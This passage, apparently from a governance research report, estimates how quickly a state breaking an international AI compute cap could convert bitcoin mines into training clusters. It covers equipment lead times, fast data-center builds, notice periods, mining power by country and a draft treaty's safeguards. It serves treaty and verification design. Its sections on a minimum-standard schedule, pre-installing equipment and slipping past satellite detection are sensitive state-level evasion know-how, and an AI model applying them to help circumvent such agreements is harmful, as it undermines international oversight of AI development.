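| UPS systems | Low 30s to 40 weeks (Linesight) | Optional for training |

The two switchgear figures differ by a factor of about two, probably in part because suppliers don't treat all buyers the same. McKinsey's *The $7 trillion data center build-out* reports that waits in North America run up to 80 weeks and that the largest cloud companies reserve factory slots early and pay extra for a firm delivery date. Some suppliers have sold their switchgear production through 2028, according to The Next Web's *US power firms scramble for transformers and turbines*.

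These numbers give mines an advantage. The average wait for a large transformer comes from a 2025 survey, and the biggest units can take much longer, up to four years according to PwC analysts cited in pv magazine (2026). A mine already has its large transformers, and a training run can do without backup generators, so a conversion avoids the two longest waits. Everything else normally arrives within 18 months, and a favored buyer could have most of it in six to nine.

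The advantage applies only to the mine's existing power capacity. A state that wanted to double a site's power would have to wait for large transformers like anyone else.

### How much time the grid connection saved

Four records from Epoch AI allow a comparison with other kinds of sites. *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026) follows a Texas campus that a developer built on cleared land, and *Fluidstack Lake Mariner* (2026) covers the AI halls beside TeraWulf's mine in New York. *Colossus 1* (2026) and *Colossus 2* (2026) cover two sites in Memphis, Tennessee, where Elon Musk's company xAI added chips faster than anyone else.

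| Site | What was there at the start | First large block of IT load | Time from start of construction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Colossus 1 | Factory with an 8 MW grid supply | 139 MW | Just over 4 months |
| Colossus 2 | Large empty building | 239 MW | Under 8 months |
| Lake Mariner, first AI hall | Mine | About 20 MW | 12 months |
| Childress, Horizon 1 | Mine | 50 MW | 14 months |
| Denton | Mine | 131 MW | 16 months |
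| Stargate Abilene | Cleared land with a 200 MW substation | 103 MW | 16 months |

Abilene's buildings went up on bare ground, but its substation dates from 2022 and, after an expansion in 2024, could supply the first two. The developer was therefore in much the same position as a mining firm putting up a new hall beside its mine. After 19 months the campus had 206 MW of IT load, while Denton had 262 MW after 20. With power already available, building from bare ground took about as long as converting an old mine.

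Lake Mariner, Childress and Denton started operating in 12 to 14 months, if Denton is counted as operating once CoreWeave had thousands of chips in place. That is roughly a year less than the 25-month average for new American sites that waited for the grid, but about the same as the 13 months for those with their own generators.

The comparison with on-site generators may already be out of date. Linesight found that the wait for large generators in the Americas grew from 60–70 weeks in 2024 to more than 100. A developer who starts today would find it harder to avoid the grid by generating power on site, so converting a mine should save more time now than it did for these projects.

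Gigawatt-scale sites take longer. In November 2025, Epoch AI estimated that reaching 1 GW of facility power takes between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction. The one-year figure was xAI's own plan for Colossus 2, which the company missed. Thirteen months after work began, the site had about 490 MW of IT load, which implies less than 700 MW of facility power. It passed 1 GW within the next ten weeks. Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed* had reported a more optimistic estimate from the analysis firm SemiAnalysis, that the site could reach a gigawatt about nine months after work began.

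### The four-month build in Memphis

Colossus 1 is the best evidence of how fast a refit can go. Epoch AI dates the start of work to 24 April 2024, when a new road appeared beside a former Electrolux factory. By 11 August, xAI had 25,000 H100s running on 35 MW of IT power. By 2 September, 131 days after the start, it had 100,000 on 139 MW. xAI puts the time at 122 days and says others had told it to expect 24 months, according to BOND's *Trends in Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

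The factory's existing substation provided only 8 MW, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. xAI added a 142 MW substation and brought in gas turbines. Aerial photographs from April 2025 showed 35 turbines, although the available permits covered only 15. The company later removed the extra ones.

Sources disagree about when the new substation was ready. *The Factory That Changed Everything*, a blog post by infrastructureresearch, says xAI built it in 97 days for $24 million and finished in August 2024. Epoch AI's notes describe the site's second substation as "almost connected" in March 2025. Either way, the regional power supplier did not approve the 150 MW of grid service until November 2024, two months after the chips were supposedly running.

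This makes the September date seem a little too early. A load of 139 MW would need about 180 MW of gross power, and according to the blog, the upgraded grid service supplied 50 MW that summer. Unless xAI already had about 130 MW of turbines running, part of the cluster was idle or throttled.

The starting date also makes the project look faster than it was, because xAI must have arranged its supply of chips before April and probably ordered much of the other equipment in advance. The blog counts from December 2023, when a company called Phoenix LLC bought the factory for $35 million, which would make the project almost nine months long. That is weak evidence, since the purchase alone doesn't show that xAI had a plan for the site. But a state that measures breakout time from its decision should expect it to take longer than 131 days.

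At a mine with 200 MW of energized capacity, xAI would not have needed the turbines or the substation. This might not have saved much time, because xAI could work on the power supply and the interior of the building at the same time. The factory also had a large closed building designed for heavy industry, which many mines lack.

A mine would help more if someone tried to repeat xAI's feat today, because gas turbines are backordered. The Next Web reports that GE Vernova's turbine backlog reached 100 GW in the first quarter of 2026. xAI still relies on turbines, and Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2* lists about 1.3 GW of on-site generation and no grid power at its second site. A state without turbines to spare could get the same head start from a mine's existing power supply.

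### What emergency powers could change

Permits and money are the easiest things for a government to provide. Phillips-Robins and colleagues write that China's system can override local opposition, speed up permits and direct capital to chosen projects. France has already picked turnkey sites for large AI data centers. But the build times above mostly start after the owner has its main permits, so waiving permits shortens the months before construction and barely changes the 12 to 16 months of building. Public money would help firms such as IREN, which has slowed down because it still has to raise billions of dollars.

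Lower standards could save more time. A state that leaves out the generators avoids a two-year wait for them. Settling the design on the first day would also avoid the late changes that added months at Denton and Childress.

A state could also accept a cheaper building. SynMax, which monitors construction by satellite, reviewed 138 data centers due in 2025 and found that Meta had built the fastest one. Meta's other projects were slower than average as a group, and SynMax concludes that the construction method matters more than the company. It excluded Meta's "TFS" projects from its typical build time because of their special purpose and higher operational risk. TFS probably stands for tensioned fabric structures, which are large industrial tents. A state that put up a tent beside a mine's substation would avoid building most of the walls and roof, but it would still need a level floor and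 the same electrical and cooling equipment.

Priority for equipment is the most valuable power, because delivery is part of the longest chain of steps in the conversion. Large companies already pay for earlier delivery, and a government could order factories to serve it first. The time saved would depend on how much of the wait is queueing. Linesight says that some delivery times have more than doubled since 2021. If half of today's 26–40 week wait for cooling equipment and switchgear is queueing, priority would cut it to 13–20 weeks, or three to five months. The assumption of half is a guess based on Linesight's broad statement, and the true saving will vary by item.

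Taking finished equipment from other construction sites would be faster still, provided the voltages and sizes matched. The United States or China could find plenty of it, but a country with only two data centers under construction would find little, and foreign suppliers might refuse to ship replacements if its breakout were public.

A government can do little to shorten the time it takes to make a large transformer. New factories won't help soon enough. Siemens Energy expects its plant in Charlotte, North Carolina, to begin production in early 2027, and Hitachi Energy's plant in Virginia should be the country's largest by 2028, according to Foley & Lardner. American factories also depend on a single domestic producer of the special steel used in transformer cores. But large transformers are the equipment that a state with mining sites is least likely to need.

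Skilled labor is harder to requisition than equipment. IREN had more than 3,000 people working on one 50 MW hall. A government could move crews from other projects and run three shifts, but it couldn't train experienced electricians and cooling engineers in a few months. McKinsey lists the workers who install, test and commission equipment among the possible bottlenecks. Only a limited number of them can also work in one hall at the same time.

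A state could shorten testing and chip installation. At Abilene, a building with roughly 50,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips took about three months to go from its first racks to full operation. According to Epoch AI, xAI added 75,000 H100s at Colossus 1 in 22 days, or 3,400 a day. That is six times the average pace at Denton, though xAI may have installed many of them earlier and only switched them on in that period. A state could follow xAI's example and start training before fixing every fault. But one bad connection can hold up thousands of chips, so the state would lose some of the time it saved on testing to interruptions in the training run.

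A favorable government and a nearby power supply were not enough to make construction fast at a data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. Officials there can tell public utilities to favor AI projects, and the site is next to a utility's power station. In October 2024 the developer, Khazna, promised to finish the 100 MW site within 15 months. Six months later it announced that the steel structures were complete, but the Federation of American Scientists found large gaps in the foundations in an image taken 18 days before the announcement. Khazna's new date for the first phase was December 2026, 26 months after the start. The published evidence doesn't show whether Khazna received any special help.

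### Three schedules

The time ranges below start at the decision to convert and end with a working cluster of about 100 to 150 MW of IT load, at a mine that already has the power. They assume the state has the chips.

| | Commercial | Prioritized | Minimum-standard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Design, permits and orders | 2–4 months | 1–2 months | 1 month |
| Waiting for equipment, with clearing and civil works | 7–12 months | 3–5 months | 1–3 months |
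| Installation, testing and chips | 5–8 months | 4–5 months | 2–4 months |
| Total | 14–24 months | 8–12 months | 4–8 months |
| Closest observed case | Childress and Denton, 14–20 months of construction | Colossus 2, under 8 months of construction | Colossus 1, just over 4 months of construction |
| Basis | Observed, with some time for design added | Inference | Inference |

The commercial schedule reflects how mining firms work now, when they must satisfy a tenant and persuade lenders. Its upper end allows for slow switchgear deliveries, but not the slowest, which would push the total past two years.

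In the prioritized schedule, the government provides money and permits and moves the project to the front of every queue, but still builds a proper liquid-cooled hall. Colossus 2 is the nearest match because xAI had money, an existing building and its own power supply. After six months, the site had 121 chillers installed, enough to cool 200 MW, and it took about six more weeks to finish connecting the turbines and batteries. A mine could have avoided most of those six weeks.

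On the minimum-standard schedule, the state does without nearly everything a tenant would insist on. It picks its best-built mine, installs air-cooled servers without generators or a full UPS, takes switchgear and cooling equipment from other projects, and starts training as soon as most of the chips work. This schedule is possible only if the building needs almost no civil works. If the mine is a row of open sheds, the conversion takes at least as long as the prioritized schedule.

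No firm has converted a mine at either of the faster speeds. The closest case is IREN's replacement of mining machines in British Columbia, which took about ten months to reach 41 MW, partly because the company was waiting for chips. The low end of each range also comes from one unusually aggressive company, and a ministry converting a mine for the first time would probably be slower. A state planning its own breakout should expect a time in the upper half of each range, though its rivals should allow for one in the lower half.

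A state could avoid all three schedules by preparing early. It might install cooling and switchgear at a mine years in advance, for some use that the agreement allows, and keep the chips elsewhere. Only the last step would remain after the decision, and the Memphis and Abilene records suggest that it takes three weeks to three months.

### Finke's four months

Finke proposed four months' notice for the case where a country outside the agreement already has the chips and is starting on the building. The signatories need to be free of the limit in time to stay ahead of that country. If it could finish building before the notice period ended, it could begin training while they were still bound, so faster construction calls for a shorter notice period.

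Four months is fairly short by the standards of other treaties, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements in an earlier study that Finke cites. The Biological Weapons Convention requires three months, and the 1991 arms treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union required six.

Finke's number is evidently based on the record build, Colossus 1, which was itself a refit of an existing industrial building. Mining firms have needed 10 to 20 months to convert their sites, which gives no reason to lower Finke's number.

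Four months even looks cautious for the case Finke has in mind. The paper assumes a limit close to what one American data center contributes to a frontier training run. The leading sites now have around a million H100-equivalents, a level that took xAI more than 15 months to reach at Colossus 2 and took Abilene 29 months. A mine on the minimum-standard schedule would have about an eighth as much computing power. The outsider would also need time to train the model after finishing the building.

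Mines make the figure less reliable if the limit is low enough for a cluster of 100 to 150 MW to matter. Finke acknowledges that construction could be quicker at the smallest scale an agreement restricts. The signatories may also notice the work late. The Federation of American Scientists lists eight stages of construction that analysts can follow from space, from site clearing and foundations to cooling equipment and commissioning. Refitting a structurally sound mining building skips the first six. If the signatories noticed only when chillers appeared two months into the work, a four-month notice period would end in month six. By then, the outsider could already be training on the minimum-standard schedule.

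A notice period also warns the remaining members that one of them is about to leave and start training. At a commercial pace, the departing state would still be waiting for its switchgear after four months. On the fastest version of the minimum-standard schedule, it could have a mine ready on the day it became free to train, and a state that had prepared the mine earlier could be ready well before that. A longer notice period would give the remaining members more warning, but it would also restrict members for longer when they faced an outsider. An agreement could avoid this conflict by requiring members to declare any large mine where they install AI-grade cooling or electrical equipment, which would warn the others before anyone gave notice.

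## How much mining power exists, and in which countries

A state in breakout can use only the mines on its own territory. Few governments measure how much electricity mines draw, so researchers estimate it from the activity of the bitcoin network. They put the world total at roughly 20 GW. More than a third of that is in the United States, and Russia and China together have nearly a third.

### From hashrate to gigawatts

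The estimate multiplies the network's hashrate by the average energy a mining machine uses per hash. Analysts give hashrate in exahashes per second (EH/s) and energy in joules per terahash, or trillion hashes (J/TH). In these units the product comes out in megawatts. A network of 1,000 EH/s whose machines average 20 J/TH therefore draws

1,000 EH/s × 20 J/TH = 20,000 MW = 20 GW.

The hashrate is the more reliable of the two numbers. Nobody counts the machines, but anyone can look up the network's difficulty, the setting that determines how hard it is to find a block. A block takes 2³² tries on average for each unit of difficulty, and blocks arrive about every 600 seconds, so

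hashrate ≈ difficulty × 2³² ÷ 600.

Bitcoin's mining difficulty rose to 145.09 trillion on 27 November 2026, according to BTC Mining Markets' *Bitcoin Difficulty +7.61% at Block 977,760* (2026). That difficulty corresponds to a network hashrate of 1,039 EH/s. A Taiwanese news report, 品傳媒's *比特幣挖礦難度上調7.61% 全網算力年減8%、礦工收益壓力擴大* (2026), gives a seven-day average of 1,033 EH/s for 23 November.

Estimates of mining power over short periods are noisy because blocks arrive at random. The network finds about 144 blocks a day, so chance alone typically moves a one-day estimate by 8% and a one-week estimate by 3%. On 26 November, for example, no block arrived for 98 minutes. By 6 December the network had probably slowed a little. Belov cites a forecast that the next adjustment would cut difficulty by 6.59%, which implies about 970 EH/s.

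The average energy per hash is much harder to estimate, because miners run machines of many ages and rarely publish the mix. Changing the assumed average can double the estimate of total power use.

| Assumed average | Basis | World total at 1,033 EH/s |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 13.5 J/TH | Every machine is an Antminer S21 XP | 13.9 GW |
| 20 J/TH | Cambridge's electricity estimate for December 2025 | 20.7 GW |
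| 23 J/TH | Every machine is an older S19K Pro | 23.8 GW |
| 28.2 J/TH | Cambridge's average for June 2024 | 29.1 GW |

An error of one joule per terahash moves the total by about 1 GW.

Dividing the network's estimated power use by its hashrate gives the best available average for mining efficiency. Cambridge's preliminary estimate for December 2025 was 190 TWh a year, which is a steady load of 21.7 GW. The network averaged 1,071 EH/s that quarter, according to TheEnergyMag's *Public Miners Shed 21% of Bitcoin Hashrate as AI Revenue Accelerates*, so each terahash took about 20 joules. Efficiency had improved quickly, as the hashrate had nearly doubled since June 2024 while TheEnergyMag reports that electricity use rose by only 38%.

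Average energy use per terahash has probably fallen further in 2026 because miners have switched off many of their older machines. At 18 J/TH and the early December hashrate, total mining power worldwide would be 17.5 GW. A range of 17 to 21 GW seems reasonable.

Cambridge also publishes a daily index that doesn't rely on a survey. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Methodology* for the index assumes that miners pay five cents per kilowatt-hour and run only machines that earn at least as much as their electricity costs. The central estimate averages all such machines, giving more weight to newer models, and adds 10% for cooling and other overheads. The upper estimate assumes that all miners use the least efficient machine that is still profitable, and adds 20% for overheads.

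This method works badly just after a crash in mining revenue. On 23 November, a miner paying five cents could break even with a machine that used up to 24.5 J/TH. By 6 December, lower revenue had reduced that limit to 15.9 J/TH. This would cut the ceiling from about 30 GW to 18 GW in two weeks, though Cambridge slows such drops by averaging the limit over 14 days. The hashrate fell by only about 6%, so most of the machines that had become unprofitable at five cents must have kept running. Some owners pay less than that, and others have already committed to buying the power.

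### Surveys, company totals and idle sites

Official figures for the United States are older and higher. The Energy Information Administration (EIA), the federal energy statistics agency, estimated that about 137 bitcoin mines were operating in 2023, according to an article republished by CARNM, a New Mexico real estate association. The article puts their consumption at 2.3% of American energy. That must be a share of electricity, because 2.3% of all American energy would be several times what the whole bitcoin network uses.

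The United States uses roughly 4,000 TWh of electricity a year, so 2.3% is an average load of about 10.5 GW. That would have been two-thirds of Cambridge's world total for June 2024, which is hard to believe. The figure is more plausible as the mines' maximum draw than as their actual use.

Company totals are closer to the estimate from the hashrate method. The same article reports that Morgan Stanley counted 6.3 GW at mining companies' large operating sites in September 2025, and another 2.5 GW under construction. The listed miners that TheEnergyMag tracks produced 319 EH/s in the second quarter of 2026, which would require 6.4 GW at 20 J/TH. That was about a third of the network's hashrate, about the same share as TheEnergyMag (2025) reported the previous autumn. Some of these companies' mines are outside the United States, and private firms run many other mines in the country.

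A hashrate estimate also misses machines that mine other currencies and sites that have power but no machines running, such as IREN's idle capacity. Because of these idle sites, the American reserve is larger than the mining load, though the EIA figure is too old to calculate by how much.

### The countries ranked

The newest country figures, for June 2026, come from *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (Philpot, 2026). The network averaged about 940 EH/s that month. The January figures come from *Top 10 Bitcoin Mining Countries of 2026* (Hashrate Index, 2026). Both belong to a series by Luxor, a mining services company. The table converts the June hashrates to power at 20 J/TH, with a range for fleets that average between 15 and 25 J/TH.

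| Country | January 2026 | June 2026 | Estimated mining load, June | Range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. United States | 400 EH/s | 345 EH/s | 6,900 MW | 5,200–8,600 MW |
| 2. Russia | 175 EH/s | 162 EH/s | 3,200 MW | 2,400–4,100 MW |
| 3. China | 125 EH/s | 115 EH/s | 2,300 MW | 1,700–2,900 MW |
| 4. Paraguay | 43 EH/s | 44 EH/s | 880 MW | 660–1,100 MW |
| 5. United Arab Emirates | 33 EH/s | 28 EH/s | 560 MW | 420–700 MW |
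| 6. Oman | 32 EH/s | 26 EH/s | 520 MW | 390–650 MW |
| 7. Canada | 28 EH/s | 24 EH/s | 480 MW | 360–600 MW |
| 8. Ethiopia | 27.5 EH/s | 23 EH/s | 460 MW | 350–580 MW |
| 9. Indonesia | 22 EH/s | 17 EH/s | 340 MW | 260–430 MW |
| 10. Norway | – | 16 EH/s | 320 MW | 240–400 MW |
| 11. Kazakhstan | 22 EH/s | 15 EH/s | 300 MW | 230–380 MW |
| 12. Georgia | – | 11 EH/s | 220 MW | 170–280 MW |

These are gross megawatts, of which AI servers could use roughly 42% to 70%.

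The order of the top four is fairly certain. China would overtake Russia only if its machines used 41% more energy per hash. The next four countries are so close that a small difference in equipment could change their order. Cheap power lets owners keep old machines running, so a country like Russia may draw more power than the table shows. Philpot says Paraguay and Ethiopia have modern hardware, which makes the middle estimate more plausible there.

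### How far to trust the maps

Most hashrate maps depend on mining pools, groups of miners who combine their machines and share the rewards. A pool can see the internet address each miner connects from. The *Methodology* for the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's map, whose data end in January 2022, describes two weaknesses. The data came from three or four pools that covered between 32% and 38% of the world's hashrate, and most of them had been based in China. Miners can also use a virtual private network (VPN) to appear to connect from somewhere else. The map persistently gave Germany and Ireland large shares, although Cambridge knew of no meaningful mining in either.

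Luxor combines pool data with data on sales of mining machines and the use of mining firmware. This should be more robust than pool data alone, because a VPN can't hide a shipment of machines. But Luxor runs a pool, trades machines and sells firmware, so its data are probably best for countries where it has customers.

According to MEXC (2026), the asset manager CoinShares estimated similar shares for the first quarter of 2026, with 38% for the United States, 17% for Russia and 13% for China. The agreement gives both estimates some support, although both firms could be missing the same hidden miners.

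Surveys have a different bias, because companies choose whether to answer. The United States made up 75.4% of the mining activity reported in the University of Cambridge's 2025 study, about twice its share on Luxor's map. Cambridge said that heavy participation by American firms had probably inflated the figure. Luxor's map is a better guide to where mines are, but the survey is more useful for estimating their electricity use.

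### The main hosts outside China

Hashrate in the United States fell from 375 to 345 EH/s between March and June 2026, the largest drop of any country. Philpot attributes this partly to miners who could no longer cover their costs and partly to sites converting to AI. Canada's hashrate fell for similar reasons. The three mines in British Columbia that IREN is converting to AI have power equal to a third of Canada's estimated mining load.

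Russia's miners use cheap gas and hydropower, and those in cold regions such as Siberia need less cooling. Hashrate Index notes that sanctions and opaque regulation keep many foreign firms away, and that domestic operators have expanded. Russia therefore has a large mining load, but outsiders have less information about its sites than about those in the United States.

Mines in the two Gulf host countries together draw about 1.1 GW, more than those in Paraguay. Both governments have backed mining directly, which would make it easier for them to take control of the sites. Because of the heat, many mines there already have better cooling than fans. Hashrate Index mentions immersion cooling in the Emirates, where miners submerge their machines in a liquid that carries off the heat. The pipes and heat exchangers in these systems might be useful in a conversion, though AI servers would need different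 tanks or plates.

Kazakhstan has dropped out of the top ten mining countries. It took in many miners after China's ban, then rationed their electricity, made them sell some of their coins through an approved exchange and closed illegal operations. Its hashrate fell by 29% in the year to June 2026. A recent decree offers tax exemptions and provisions for gas-powered mining, so some of the lost mining could return in 2027.

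Paraguay and Ethiopia host miners because large dams produce more power than local customers buy. Paraguay's surplus comes from Itaipú, on the Brazilian border, and Ethiopia's from the Grand Ethiopian Renaissance Dam. Ethiopia stopped issuing new mining permits in mid-2025, and its state investment company is seeking ownership stakes in new facilities. Bhutan's government also mines with hydropower. Philpot gives no figure for Bhutan, but it ranks below Kazakhstan, which is eleventh, so its mines draw less than 300 MW, assuming an efficiency of 20 J/TH.

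A country can ban mining and still have mines, as Venezuela does. It reaffirmed its national ban in May 2026, but its hashrate rose from about 5 to 6 EH/s between March and June. The state runs most of the mines, using power that the national grid can't deliver to other customers, while police close private ones. Sites like these may have plenty of generating capacity but a poor connection to anywhere else.

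Iran had about 9 EH/s of mining power, or 180 MW at 20 J/TH, before American and Israeli strikes on its military and energy infrastructure in late February 2026. By June it had 2 EH/s, or 40 MW. The state had supported mining as a way around sanctions, but emergency power cuts shut most of it down. A state that expects an attack during breakout can't count on its mines keeping grid power.

### Mining in China since the 2021 ban

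The estimate for China is the least certain of the large ones. China hosted roughly half of the network when its government banned mining in 2021. World hashrate fell to a low of 57.47 EH/s on 27 June, according to Cambridge Judge Business School, and recovered to 193.64 EH/s by 21 December as miners moved abroad.

Cambridge's map showed China's share of mining power at almost zero in July and August 2021, then at more than 20% in September. Cambridge notes that miners could hardly have found or built that many secret sites in a month. More likely, many never stopped mining and hid their location until the first wave of enforcement had passed. Cambridge concluded that a large underground industry existed, much of it in small, scattered sites using off-grid electricity.

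Mining has continued in China. Hashrate Index's *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (2025) put the country at 145 EH/s, or 14.1% of the network, in the last quarter of 2025. At 20 J/TH, that much mining draws 2.9 GW. TheMinerMag's *Miner Weekly* (2025) linked the recovery of Chinese mining to Xinjiang, a region in the far west, and reported rumors of police raids there in October.

More raids followed in Xinjiang in December 2025, and experts blamed them for a later decline, according to the cryptocurrency news site ForkLog. Index.vn repeats a claim that the authorities shut down roughly 400,000 machines. If each were an S19K Pro, together they would have produced 48 EH/s and drawn 1.1 GW. Luxor's estimate for China fell by only 20 EH/s between the autumn and January. Either the machines were much older, at about 50 terahashes per second each, many soon restarted, or one of the numbers is wrong.

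China's hashrate then fell to 120 EH/s in March and 115 EH/s in June, 21% below the autumn figure. The whole network shrank by about 9% over the same period, so enforcement probably contributed to China's decline, along with the fall in mining revenue. Hashrate Index still describes some of the industry as "semi-tolerated" and says seasonal hydropower in Sichuan helps sustain it.

The 2.3 GW in the table is a rough estimate for machines that mostly operate in secret. Beijing would have to find the sites before it could convert them, and many may be too small or have grid connections too weak to be worth converting. The legal mines that closed in 2021 had grid connections too, but utilities have had five years to give that power to other customers.

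### A few large sites and many small ones

National totals don't show whether a country's mining power is at one substation or spread across a hundred. The largest known site in North America is 250 times the size of the smallest.

| Site | Power |
| --- | --- |
| Cango's planned small AI site | 3 MW |
| Keel, Washington State | 18 MW |
| IREN, Canal Flats | 30 MW |
| IREN, Prince George | 50 MW |
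| IREN, Mackenzie | 80 MW |
| Core Scientific, Marble | 100 MW |
| Hut 8, Vega | About 205 MW |
| Core Scientific, Pecos | 300 MW |
| IREN, Childress | 750 MW |

The EIA figures suggest that American mining sites average about 75 MW, or more if the agency lacked capacity data for some of its 137 sites. But averages can mislead. IREN's four mining sites average 228 MW, although Childress has 82% of their combined power and each of the other three has 80 MW or less.

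A gigawatt of mining power could be two sites of about 500 megawatts, each about two-thirds the size of Childress, or 56 sites of about 18 megawatts, the size of Keel's in Washington. The small sites would be much harder to use for a single training run.

A large American site can have more power than the entire mining industry of many other countries. The grid connection at Childress is bigger than the estimated mining load of the United Arab Emirates, and Pecos had as much power for mining as all the miners in Kazakhstan now use. A smaller host country might still have one or two sites of 100 MW or more, but hashrate maps wouldn't show them. To find them, an inspector would need a list of substations, power contracts or satellite images.

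### A shrinking reserve

The listed miners that TheEnergyMag tracks cut their combined hashrate by 13.4%, from 368.3 EH/s in the last quarter of 2025 to 319.0 EH/s in the second quarter of 2026, while the whole network shrank by 10.6%. Bitdeer, which makes its own machines, expanded by 44%, and the other listed miners' combined hashrate fell by 21.2%. TheEnergyMag's *Miner Weekly* (2026) later put the listed miners' loss at 56 EH/s, or 15%. At 20 J/TH, that would free 1.1 GW, and somewhat more if they mostly retired older, less efficient machines.

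Much of this power is going to AI. A converted site is no longer spare capacity, because AI servers already use its electricity and inspectors enforcing a compute cap would watch it like any other data center. Power can also sit idle for months between mining and AI, as at IREN. Keel finished shutting down its American mines in the second quarter of 2026, before it had any revenue from AI.

Miners moved other machines or switched them off. Cango, which began mining in late 2024, cut its hashrate from 44.8 EH/s to 31.3 EH/s in one quarter, and TheEnergyMag expected it to fall to 16.5 EH/s in the next. The company retired inefficient machines, rented out some of its hashrate and shifted capacity to cheaper regions. A fall in hashrate can therefore exaggerate how much mining power a country has permanently lost.

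The network's partial recovery after June supports this. Difficulty fell to 124.93 trillion that month and climbed back to 148.36 trillion in October, according to EconoTimes' *Bitcoin Mining Difficulty Sets a Record 374-Day Gap Below Its Peak* (2026). By the formula above, hashrate rose from about 894 to 1,062 EH/s. Conversions to AI continued throughout, so miners elsewhere must have restarted old machines or installed new ones. If the listed miners kept shrinking by 13.4% every six months, they would lose half their hashrate in about two and a half years, but a higher bitcoin price could slow or reverse that.

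For now, the incentive to convert is getting stronger. In early September, an Antminer S21 Pro earned $113 per megawatt-hour, while companies that rented powered buildings to AI tenants earned a median of about $175 to $180. Bitmain's newest machine earned $179, so a miner who owned it would have gained little revenue by switching. By December, even the more efficient S21 XP earned about $59.

Only about 10% of the mining firms in Cambridge's newer survey had moved any power to AI. Of the rest, more than 40% were definitely exploring a move to AI or similar computing, and 10% had definitely ruled it out. They named capital spending as the largest obstacle. Listed companies attract attention because they can raise money and sign large tenants, but they have only a third of the hashrate.

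The reserve may also move toward countries whose governments own the mines. The investment firm VanEck, which has a financial interest in bitcoin, argues in its *Mid-May 2026 Bitcoin ChainCheck* (2026) that state-backed miners are the natural successors to American companies leaving mining for AI. So far the shift is small. The American share of global hashrate fell from 37.5% in January to 36.7% in June, and the hashrate of the Emirates and Oman fell faster than America's.

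## How much a state in breakout would gain from its mines

A state that broke a compute cap would need its mines only if it held AI chips and had nowhere better to run them. Proposed agreements mostly leave the chips in working data centers, which would give many states a better place to run them. A state that did need a mine could run about 70,000 H100-equivalents on 100 MW of mining power, enough to match the largest publicly known training run in about seven months.

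### When a state would need its mines

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international AI agreements and found only one that requires countries to gather their AI chips into monitored facilities. That proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Member countries would have 120 days to register every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents and bring it into a facility declared to the treaty's technical body.

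A large data center would mostly just have to let inspectors in. Sites with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents could typically keep running existing AI models from the first day, under monitoring. Owners of clusters of fewer than 1,000 would have to ship their chips to a bigger site and use them remotely. If inspectors couldn't tell what a site's chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off.

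Most of a state's chips would therefore still be connected to power and cooling on the day it broke the agreement, because a few large sites hold the vast majority of them. The state could expel the inspectors and start training at those sites, so a mine would save it no time. Before training, it might have to replace some network equipment, since the draft allows limits on the traffic between chips that let a site run models but not train them efficiently.

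MIRI's team knows that keeping the chips makes breakout quick. It calculates that 100,000 H100-equivalents would pass its draft's limit of 10²⁴ operations in about three hours. The team considered decommissioning the chips and the industry that makes them, which a country might then need a decade or more to rebuild. It chose to keep the chips for their benefits and rely on verification and enforcement.

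Mines become useful when a state has chips but no powered building for them.

| Where the chips are | What the state lacks | Value of a mine |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In their own data centers, running or switched off | Little or nothing | None |
| Moved to a larger monitored site | Nothing, if the site can power them all | None, or some extra capacity |
| In storage, outside any server hall | A powered building | High |
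| Just made | A powered building | High |
| In a data center that the agreement closed | A powered building, unless the old one can reopen | Low to high |
| Abroad, destroyed or locked by a rival | Chips | None |

Chip storage could become common under a stricter agreement, such as one that required the most powerful chips to be removed from their racks. The MIRI draft already counts surplus and decommissioned chips as working ones until inspectors certify their destruction. It also requires inspectors to track each new chip from the factory to a declared site, and lets the treaty's governing council cap yearly production so that no member can stockpile chips for a breakout.

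The last row of the table covers stronger safeguards. MIRI's team suggests that the United States and China could install switches that let each permanently disable the other's clusters, or that members could keep important AI infrastructure in third countries. A mine would not help a state get around either safeguard. It also would not help a state that withdrew under the agreement's rules, because the MIRI draft requires 12 months' notice, during which the state must hand over or disable its chip clusters. The state would then have no chips to install in its mines.

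Mines would help a state in breakout most if an agreement had emptied its data centers but left the chips intact. Removing the chips from their racks lengthens breakout by the time needed to house them again, and using a mine would save part of that time.

### From mining power to AI chips

A rough estimate of what a country's mines could run is

H100-equivalents ≈ mining megawatts × share of sites usable × IT share of gross power × H100-equivalents per megawatt of IT load.

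The result can't exceed the chips the state holds but has no other powered site for. By the earlier rule, the first three terms turn 100 MW of mining into 42 to 70 MW for AI equipment. The higher figure applies to a single mine that the state has picked for its suitability.

The last term comes from Core Scientific's two converted mines, Denton and Marble. Epoch AI estimates that Denton has 253,000 H100-equivalents on 262 MW of IT power, or 966 per megawatt, and that Marble has 79,000 on 65 MW, or 1,215 per megawatt. The ratios differ even though Epoch AI assumes Nvidia B200 chips at both sites.

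The gap probably comes from a difference in method. When Epoch AI knows how many chips a site has, it multiplies that number by the speed of the chip. Otherwise it estimates that number by dividing the site's power by the power each chip needs, including its share of the server and network. Epoch AI doesn't state on the published pages which method it used for these sites, but the arithmetic at each site fits one of the two.

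At Denton, Core Scientific reported more than 50,000 GPUs in March 2026. A B200 in these systems is about 2.53 times as fast as an H100, which gives 126,000 H100-equivalents, the same as Epoch AI's figure for that month. Epoch AI's estimate for the full campus is double that. At Marble, a 1.2-kilowatt chip needs 2.09 kilowatts when multiplied by Epoch AI's usual allowance of 1.74. At that rate, 65 MW can power about 31,000 chips, or 79,000 H100-equivalents, which also matches Epoch AI's figure.

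Denton's figure therefore seems to rest on a company's chip count, while Marble's assumes that chips use all the available power. Epoch AI also gives a partial chip count for Marble, whose first two halls, with 37 MW, supported about 15,000 GPUs. Using that count gives Marble about 1,020 H100-equivalents per megawatt, which removes most of the difference from Denton.

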